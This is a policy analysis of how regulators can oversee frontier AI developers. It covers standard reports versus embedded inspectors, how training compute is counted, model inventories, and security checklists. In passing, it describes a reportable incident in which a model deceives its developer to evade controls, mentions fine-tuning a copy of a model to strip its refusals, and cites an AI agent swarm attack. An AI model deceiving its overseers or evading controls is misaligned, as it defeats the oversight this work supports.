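# Which frontier AI risk indicators can be standardized and which need discretionary inspection

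## What is the difference between a standard report and an inspector's judgement?

Governments and outside assessors have two main ways of learning how safely an advanced AI company works. They can make every company fill in the same report, or they can send inspectors who decide for themselves what to look at. A company can report how much computation a training run used in one field of a form. But to find out why a launch went ahead after a tester objected, an inspector has to learn that there was an objection, talk to the tester and to whoever overruled the tester, and judge whether the reasons are sound.

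Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A risk indicator is any information that helps an overseer judge how likely a developer's activities are to cause serious harm. A standard form is a report for which the regulator sets the same fields, definitions and units for every developer in advance. In a discretionary inspection, the inspector chooses what to look at, whom to ask and when to dig further. An embedded assessment is an inspection by outsiders with employee-level access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Forms suit hard information, which keeps its meaning when someone writes it as a number and passes it on, while inspectors gather soft information, which depends on context and on who gathered it.

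California already has something close to a standard form. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, says a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reasons are harder to standardize than the date or the yes-or-no answer about internal use. For example, an incident qualifies if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Someone at the company has to decide whether the increase is material before filing a report, so the company reports only the incidents it judges to qualify. Unless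 a whistleblower reveals the others, finding them takes someone with access to the company's records.

### Supervision, and why it involves discretion

Bank regulators have long combined both methods in what is called supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes the same for AI. He describes supervision as a combination of strong powers for public servants to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, examine new products before they reach the market and require changes. They can respond to concerns with anything from informal guidance to a delayed launch or formal enforcement.

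Wills proposes that a legislature forbid certain AI activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start from regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information about anything that looked odd, and sit in on meetings.

A standard report form fixes in advance what every developer must hand over. A supervisor who can demand something that isn't on the form has to use judgement about which document to request, from which company, and when. If a legislature tried to remove that choice with a rule, such as requiring developers to hand over the previous month's logs after every reported incident, it would only add another item to the form. To get records that the rule's drafters failed to foresee, someone would still need the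 power to ask for them on a hunch. Demanding everything wouldn't remove the choice either, because a large developer produces far more records than an outside team could read, and the team would still have to pick what to open first.

Discretion over how to act is separate, and a government could in principle grant one without the other. Wills joins them partly because a company has some reason to be candid if it expects lighter treatment in return.

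### Where forms fall short

Standard reports alone work badly when companies can game them, when outsiders struggle to understand the company, and when safety can worsen quickly between reports. These conditions help justify the close supervision of banks and nuclear plants. Frontier AI meets them too, though the evidence is better for some conditions than for others.

A standard report is easier to game than an inspection, because a company that knows the questions in advance can arrange to answer them well without becoming any safer. An inspector who may ask for anything is harder to prepare for. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that there are several defensible ways to count the computation that goes into a model, which gives developers an incentive to keep their models just below a legal threshold. This is only an incentive, and the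 evidence of actual gaming comes mostly from finance. Ball and Ramakrishnan also do not recommend more inspectors. They worry that audits of training practices would burden everyone without improving safety, and would prefer a different trigger for regulation, such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research. Sometimes a standard that companies can game is better replaced with another standard than with an inspection.

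Complexity is harder to design away. Banks and nuclear engineers have widely accepted risk measures, Value at Risk and core damage frequency, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Much of the risk also lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo's business is testing AI models and it has taken steps to become an embedded assessor, so it has a stake in the argument, but the examples are good. The policy writer Anton Leicht adds a company's decisions about how to set up a training run, which may matter long before there is a product to test. He would therefore have a few outsiders follow the staff's chat channels, read logs, sit in the cafeteria and ask to talk to executives.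 Learning how a particular company works takes time, which is also a reason to keep the same people there.

Standard reports can also lag behind development. SB 53 has large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Leicht notes that a week after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, the company revealed that it was already using a better model internally. At that pace, three months is a long time between reports. Tests just before release can also come too late. Apollo argues that they could not have caught the problem behind the recent attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because it arose much earlier in development. But inspection isn't always timely either. Leicht complains that when developers do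 invite evaluators in after an incident, the evaluators get six days and then have to explain everything they were not allowed to see or do.

An automated data feed is a standard form that a machine fills in continuously. In American securities markets, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body under government oversight, receives automated reports of transactions and searches them by algorithm for signs of manipulation. Regulators could one day receive something similar from AI data centres, or from the monitoring systems that developers run on their own models. Software can only search that many records if they share the same format and meanings. A feed therefore misses what other standard forms miss, because delivering information more often doesn't change who decides what to ask.

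### What forms do better

Inspectors at different companies may ask different questions and judge the same conduct differently. Wills concedes that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and that supervised companies may not always know how to comply. With a standard report, every developer at least gets the same questions and can read them beforehand.

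Fixed questions also force the regulator to define its terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when a rule leaves its central term vague, some companies do more than they need to out of caution, others accidentally do too little and suffer for it, and the public pays for extra enforcement and litigation while getting less protection. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, with a preference for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before it starts training.

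An overseer can also compare standard reports with one another. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that policymakers and outside experts need comparable information to assess the risks of different systems for themselves. It proposes sorting reports into categories that determine who can read them. Information about development and deployment would go only to government, while information about risks and mitigations would also go to other developers and independent experts. An inspector's notes seem hard to divide this way in advance. California's legislature found the voluntary reports that developers were already publishing too inconsistent, and concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

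The most important practical difference may be cost. Once a standard form exists, adding another company creates little extra work for the regulator, but each company under inspection needs its own skilled inspectors, and AI companies can outbid the government for them. Leicht thinks the US government currently lacks the talent and expertise for the job. Wills notes that supervisors who hold a developer's secrets also become a target for hackers, a risk that is smaller with a form that collects less information.

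Wills takes such costs seriously enough to treat supervision as a last resort. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. He applies this test to the whole industry, but one could apply it to each piece of information instead, and it might then give different results for training compute and safety culture. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) is compatible with this approach. It recommends broad principles under close and flexible oversight, but also notes that governments can already specify categories of information for developers to report.

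### The position in December 2026

American state laws rely mainly on developers' written reports. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, defends this approach as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Legislators in both states removed a requirement for outside assessment from their drafts, CSIS found, so developers need only disclose whether they used it. Illinois modelled its law on the other two (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026) but requires annual independent audits (Edinger,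 *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California has also passed two laws that set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

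A published framework is not quite a standard form, because SB 53 prescribes ten headings but each developer fills them with its own definitions. The headings include capability thresholds, cybersecurity and risks from internal use. Two developers can both obey the law and still set dangerous-capability thresholds so different that nobody can compare them. An audit is not necessarily a discretionary inspection either. The new California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which ties the auditor's questions to the statute.

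The companies themselves have widened access, at first through pilot assessments. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company's offices. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could also publish key findings about risks, incidents and the access they did or did not receive, without Anthropic's editorial control. Within hours Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The AI Evaluator Forum soon called for safeguards in an open letter with over 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). For example,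 no frontier company should own or govern its evaluators, or make their pay depend on what they find.

Anthropic began giving such access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz considers the terms weaker than Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, like compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. So a developer may already have an indicator as a single number but be willing to share it only in confidence, either with an assessor or on a form that only the state sees.

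These assessors have about half of what Wills calls supervision. Amodei's pledge, as Ough reports it, gives them no power to delay a launch. Leicht, who wants the government to back such assessors, accepts that the government would have to decide separately on any step beyond finding things out. The assessors also depend on the companies they assess for access, and Leicht expects the danger that they become too friendly with those companies to be greatest while companies can still choose whether to let anyone in.

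An overseer that can use both standard reports and inspectors' judgement still has to decide what to use each one for. There are seven main indicators it could collect, and each includes some information that a company could enter on a form and some that an inspector would have to investigate.

| Indicator | A form could record | An inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model | The total for each model | What the developer left out of the count |
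| Model inventory: a register of the models a developer holds, with their versions, status and uses | The entries | Whether any model is missing |
| Security controls: measures that protect models, code or data, such as access limits or logging | Which measures exist | Whether staff work around them |
| Internal deployment: a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations, often before any public release | How many models are in use, and where | What staff let the models do unchecked |
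| Emerging capabilities: things a model turns out to be able to do that no existing test measures | Scores on the existing tests | What researchers have noticed outside the tests |
| Safety culture: the shared habits and expectations that decide how people treat risk when no rule settles the matter | How many concerns staff raised | Whether people with doubts keep quiet |
| Decision-making quality: how well a developer weighs evidence and objections before it acts | Who approved a launch, and when | Why they went ahead over a tester's objection |

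## Can training compute and model inventories be reported on a standard form?

Training compute looks like the easiest of the seven indicators to put on a form because it is a single number, developers need it for planning, and lawmakers in Europe and California already use it to decide which models to regulate. But the total depends on what the developer counts, so two people who honestly count the compute for the same model can get totals on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

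### Counting the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which is 2 operations per parameter. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which adds roughly 4 more, for a total of about 6 operations per parameter per token. Generating a token takes only about 2 per parameter, because the model runs only forwards.

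The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, estimate training compute as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P should be the number of active parameters. If a model has eight times as many parameters as it activates for each token, entering the total would overstate its compute eightfold. The formula also omits the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones. This is negligible for short texts but grows with length, so the formula can underestimate compute for models trained on very long transcripts.

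Suppose a developer is training a model with 2×10¹¹ active parameters. First, a larger teacher model with 4×10¹¹ active parameters writes 5×10¹³ tokens of synthetic data. The developer keeps the best of this data and discards the rest. It then trains the new model on 3×10¹³ tokens of text, including the synthetic data it kept, in a stage called pretraining. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The model writes 2×10¹³ tokens during this stage and learns from all of them.

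| Stage | Calculation | Operations | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 2×10¹¹ × 3×10¹³ | 3.6×10²⁵ | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | (2 + 6) × 2×10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ | 3.2×10²⁵ | Included | Included |
| Teacher's synthetic data | 2 × 4×10¹¹ × 5×10¹³ | 4×10²⁵ | Included if the data stay private | Unclear |

The total is 6.8×10²⁵ operations without the teacher model's computation and 1.08×10²⁶ with it. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations, so whether this model is legally a frontier model depends on whether the teacher's computation is counted.

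The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For private synthetic data, this includes the compute used to generate samples they discard. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The EU total for the invented model is therefore 1.08×10²⁶. If the developer published the synthetic data, the compute the teacher model used to generate it would not count, since nobody may be able to tell such data from other public text. Developers never count compute used to train the teacher, run safety tests, or run experiments that only teach the staff something.

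California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A lawyer could argue that the teacher's writing was part of the original run, or that it was preparation, like cleaning up text from the web. A lawyer could also count only the tokens the developer kept. If it kept one in five, the teacher would add 0.8×10²⁵, bringing the total to 7.6×10²⁵, still under SB 53's threshold. The dispute wouldn't matter under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that any model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, because this model is far above that on every reading. In California, if the developer had no larger model, the dispute would determine whether SB 53's duties for frontier developers applied at all.

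### Can developers report compute accurately?

Training compute and model inventories can be reported on a standard form once the regulator has settled what to count. The Commission asks for compute to two significant figures and accepts an error of up to 30%, provided the developer documents its method and assumptions. That margin is harmless when a model is far from a threshold but matters more near one. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a developer could report 9×10²⁵ when the true figure was 1.17×10²⁶ and still be within the tolerance.

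An overseer can also check the number against hardware use. The Commission lets developers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and half that speed in practice, this comes to about 6.5×10²³ operations. On the same assumptions, 6.8×10²⁵ operations would take about 38 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for 80 days. The overseer could check data-centre logs for use on that scale. The two figures won't match exactly, partly because chips tend to run less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training, but the gap would be large if the developer had left out a whole stage.

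It is harder to check whether a developer has sorted its compute into the right categories. The Commission counts compute used for discarded samples from a successful batch of synthetic data, but not compute used for a failed synthetic data experiment. A developer that generated ten batches and used one could describe the other nine as discarded samples or as failed experiments. An inspector would have to read the experiment records, and perhaps ask the researchers what they were trying to do, to decide which description is right. This is a small, well-defined task, and most of the form would still be usable without it.

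A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by asking for the compute used in each part of training instead of the total. The form could have separate lines for pretraining, reinforcement learning, and generating synthetic data, both kept and discarded, along with the name of any teacher model. The regulator could then calculate the total under any rule, and recalculate old totals if the rule changed. The form should also include the number format. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers, yet the Commission counts every operation equally, so the same chips running for the same time can produce different totals.

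### Does compute still indicate risk?

An accurate training compute figure can still be a poor indicator of a model's danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

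Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute a teacher model spends on synthetic data, the item that moved the invented model across the threshold. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more.

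If California counts training compute the way Anthropic does, SB 53 might not require Anthropic to report a serious incident with a Claude model that was recently among the best in the world. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained one model above the compute threshold, but the duty to report critical safety incidents applies only to frontier models. For models below the threshold, the law only encourages a report.

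One reason for the drift is better algorithms, which get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year. Another is reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. A full count of compute would include reinforcement learning, but a single total can't show which stage the operations went into. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss,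 the measure of text prediction behind these comparisons, has been falling about seven times faster at OpenAI since early 2026. Reporting it instead of compute, however, would miss reinforcement learning altogether.

Counting compute for each model also leaves out most of what a developer does with its chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $110 million, or roughly 1% of that, assuming $2 per chip-hour and the H100 figures above. The rest pays for uses such as serving customers and running experiments. This makes Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate by a company's yearly research spending look better, because it would cover a developer that makes many efficient models but no enormous one.

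### Compute as a first filter

Compute can still serve as a simple first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. The AI Act uses this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training isn't finished. Capability scores can't give the same warning because they require a model to test, although developers do forecast them.

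Compute thresholds misclassify some models, so regulators need a way to correct the errors. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and can overrule the threshold in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and pointing to safeguards won't help. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. California has no such override. The state reviews its definitions every year, but the Legislature would have to adopt any recommended changes.

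Compute may also keep some of its value as an indicator because some improvements in training help mainly in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small developer that copied the leaders' methods would then get only part of the benefit. Nesov similarly argues that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3×10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses, and further progress would lower the figure again.

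Lowering the threshold is the obvious way to cover capable models that it misses. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the invented model on any reading, and probably many of the Claude models below California's threshold. Sacks objects that a 10²⁵ cutoff would burden smaller developers and give an advantage to richer laboratories. That burden would be small if companies above the cutoff only had to report a few numbers, but large if they had to host a team of inspectors. A low compute threshold therefore makes sense for deciding who fills in the form, but much less sense for deciding who gets inspected, where evidence about capabilities and uses should count for more.

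The drift is a bigger problem when nobody knows the developer exists. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that anyone able to exploit them would need a cluster large enough to be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, a secret project could use a smaller cluster and avoid detection. Regulating Anthropic or OpenAI is easier because the regulator can ask the company for a list of its models, whatever their size.

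### What a model inventory would contain

Banks have kept model inventories for years. In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. SR 26-2 succeeded it in 2026. The models were mostly statistical tools for tasks such as pricing loans or estimating losses, and a bank could lose a lot of money by trusting a bad model or using a good one for the wrong purpose. SR 11-7 told banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry was to list the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation, meaning independent checks that the model works as intended.

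Including unfinished and retired models is the part most worth copying. A frontier developer's riskiest model may be one that it hasn't released, and an old model kept in storage is still worth stealing. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require such a list, so readers couldn't tell how many models the developer holds.

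The Model Documentation Form, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, already covers much of the rest. It has fields for a model's name and versions, any earlier models it builds on, its architecture and size, how the developer distributes it, and the data, compute and energy used to train it. The form shows whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request. The form does not cover models that stay inside the company, because the documentation duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market.

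A frontier inventory could combine the two and add what neither needed to ask:

| Field | What the developer would enter | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique name, a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the parameters, and the model it came from | EU form |
| Compute | Operations at each stage of training, and the number format | EU form, with more detail |
| Status | In training, in internal use, released, stored or retired, with dates | SR 11-7 |
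| Use | Which teams or customers use it, for what, and any restrictions | SR 11-7 and EU form |
| Permissions | Whether it can run code, reach the internet, spend money or start other agents | New |
| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitors are active, and how they differ from the public version | New |
| Tests | What testers examined, when, and which version they had | SR 11-7, adapted |
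| Owner | The person answerable for the entry, and the date of the next review | SR 11-7 |

Most of these entries are hard information. A file either matches its fingerprint or doesn't, and two clerks would agree on the date a model went into internal use. The entry for use is softer. "Research assistance" could mean that a few people ask the model questions or that it runs most of the experiments, and finding out which takes more than an inventory. The public version of the list would have to be short, since a thief could use a full one to learn which file to look for.

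### What counts as one model

People disagree about what deserves an entry in the table. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the parameters, known as checkpoints. If the invented developer saved one every two hours for 80 days, it would have 960. Checkpoints are easy to count, but most are never used, and listing all 960 would make the few that matter hard to find. Yet some may need an entry, because a checkpoint can become a product. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, which would make them two checkpoints from one long training run.

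The Commission takes the broad view that a model begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer does to it afterwards. This keeps the paperwork manageable and stops developers from resetting their compute total by renaming the model. But it gives odd results when another company modifies the model, because that company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if its work takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose another firm had carried out the invented model's reinforcement learning, which took 3.2×10²⁵ operations. The original would have taken 7.6×10²⁵ operations, including the teacher's work, so the threshold would be about 2.5×10²⁵. The firm would therefore become the provider of a modified model with its own documentation, whereas the same work by the original developer would not create a new model.

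The one-third rule is a sensible way to decide who must file the paperwork, but it would be a very poor test of whether the danger has changed. A researcher can fine-tune a copy of a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which may take a tiny fraction of the original compute. For safety purposes, a copy without refusals needs its own inventory entry more than a slightly better version of the public model does.

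Tools raise a different difficulty because they can change what a model can do without changing its parameters. A model that can only answer questions poses less risk than an identical one that can run code and send email. Giving every combination of model and tools its own entry would make the list impractically long, and some combinations last only minutes. Teams of agents are even harder to list, because one team may contain hundreds of copies of several models, with some agents starting others as the work requires. A list of parameter files would omit the team, even though the team can be what does the harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents.

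SR 11-7 told banks to list a variation of a model separately, with a cross-reference to related models, whenever the variation warranted its own validation. Under the same rule, an AI inventory would give a new entry to anything different enough to need new safety tests. That would include a copy of a model with its refusals removed, or a standing arrangement that lets a team of agents change the company's code, but usually not a single checkpoint. The inventory would then have one list of parameter files and another of the settings in which the developer uses them, with links between the two. Short-lived teams of agents could share an entry if they had the same permissions and the same size limit.

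This rule is weak because someone has to decide what needs new tests, and the developer has a reason to decide that little does. SB 53 already has this problem. It requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Two companies doing much the same things might list five models and fifty, so the regulator would learn nothing by comparing the counts.

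The form could require a new entry whenever a developer removes a safeguard, grants a permission from a fixed list, or lets people outside the training team use a new set of parameters. These fixed triggers would produce some pointless entries, and the regulator would have to update the list of permissions as agents learn to do new things. But two companies that did the same thing would report it the same way. Developers could still add entries on their own judgement, and inspectors could question the ones they left out.

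Even a well-designed inventory can't reveal a model that the developer failed to enter. Auditors look for missing items by picking something in the warehouse and checking whether it appears in the records. An inspector could do the same with large files in storage or jobs running on the chips. The compute figures offer another check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company divides its compute, with embedded evaluators to monitor the numbers. If a company's breakdown showed far more training compute than its listed models could account for, the inspector would have reason to ask what the rest was used for.

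## How much of a developer's security can a checklist show?

A model inventory shows an overseer which files a thief might want, but not whether the developer's security controls would keep a thief from getting them. For each control, the overseer needs to know whether it exists, whether it covers everything it should, and whether it would stop a capable attacker.

A developer can truthfully tick a box to say that it uses multifactor authentication, which requires staff to log in with a second item, such as a hardware key, as well as a password. Coverage can be measured by counting accounts. If 3,960 of 4,000 accounts require the second item, coverage is 99%, but an attacker needs only one of the other 40. The percentage also leaves out any account missing from the list, such as an old test account that everyone has forgotten. Even complete coverage wouldn't show that the control works, since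 an attacker may get in without logging in.

A checklist works well for showing whether a security control exists, but it can only partly show what the control covers. It can record whether the control works only after someone has tried to get past it.

### From attackers to a list of controls

Some developers' security frameworks draw on five security levels from RAND, an American research organization. Each successive level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on a model's weights, or parameters, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

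| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the controls | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy | Outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security | Continuous attack tests, some by an elite outside team that can see the code |
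| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers | Attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight layers | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

To fill the levels with controls, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff. With experts' help, they scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. A control against a particular attack goes into the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for that attack. If an attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the control against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are out of reach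 for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case a control failed. Each level also includes every control from the levels below it.

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, but its list of controls for each level is only an estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. So a developer that lacks many SL3 controls is probably vulnerable to criminal syndicates, but having them all doesn't establish that it is safe from them. RAND warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about the top two levels, with some thinking the SL3 controls would stop any attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. *SL5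 Standard for AI Security* (2026) attempts to turn the highest of these disputed levels into requirements for data centres.

Even a simple number from these lists can mislead. Suppose two developers each report four layers of security, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each layer. If the first developer's layers are independent, the attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past all four. But if one administrator's account controls all four of the second developer's layers, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of taking over that account, the chance is at least one in ten. Someone who understands the design has to work out what the layers share.

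Coverage is just as hard to establish when nobody knows where all the copies are. RAND points out that one less secure copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system. Software can at least search for weights, because they are files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas, but nobody can list every copy of an idea, because ideas sit in code, messages and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation. Such a leak could matter a great deal, since better algorithms let a developer train a capable model with less compute.

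### Letting software do the checking

The US government has tried to replace written claims about security with evidence collected by software. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services for federal agencies. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes the older process. A provider wrote a security plan, often 800 or 1,000 pages or more, and an independent assessor audited it once a year, so the plan could be out of date for most of the year.

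FedRAMP 20x, a new process that began as a pilot in 2025, replaces most of this prose with a machine-readable file and a set of Key Security Indicators. The first pilot had seven indicators, divided into 51 checks, and the programme aimed to automate more than 80% of its requirements. One check is that the provider limits incoming and outgoing traffic for all its information resources. Software can read the settings of every registered machine, list the exceptions, and repeat this an hour later. This shows whether the limits exist and largely whether they cover every machine, and it catches settings that someone changes after the auditor has left. Another check is that the provider designs its systems to "minimize the attack surface", the parts an attacker can reach. The settings don't show whether those parts are as few as they could be, so an engineer has to judge. Some checks stayed manual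 in the first pilot. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second pilot required automated checks to cover at least 70% of the indicators.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* explains that the programme is deliberately vague about what providers should do for each indicator, and in most cases sets no specific numbers. Two providers can therefore report on the same indicator, in the same file format, with different measurements. That may suit an agency that is choosing a cloud service and can read both explanations, but a regulator that wanted to compare frontier developers would also have to specify the measurements.

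FedRAMP has also tried to automate checks on whether a provider devotes enough staff and money to security. For services at its low security level, FedRAMP accepted the provider's own statement about its budget or staffing. For the moderate level, it planned to expect automated evidence that security staff take part in common operations. Software could, for example, count how many changes a security engineer approved, but an engineer who approved every change without reading it would score highly.

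The programme is now past the pilot stage. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that FedRAMP finalized the rules in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at Class C, which is close to the old moderate level. Frontier developers couldn't simply adopt the indicators, however. The first set left out physical protection, which matters a lot to anyone guarding weights, though a company renting space in someone else's data centre can leave it to its host. RAND's SL4 includes FedRAMP's stricter High standard as only one of dozens of items.

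Teuscher, who led several submissions to the pilot and had worked for a seller of compliance software, reports that the new process saved time and needed only one or two full-time engineers. This is evidence about how much work compliance takes, but it doesn't show that attackers get in less often.

### Does compliance improve security?

Older security rules offer less evidence than one might hope. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found too little public data to say which approaches produce the best security, but they could say more about whether organizations do what they report.

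In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects American patients' records, the health department relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication and some that managed known weaknesses badly. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. These companies lacked basic controls they were supposed to have, so even a yes-or-no answer needs an occasional check.

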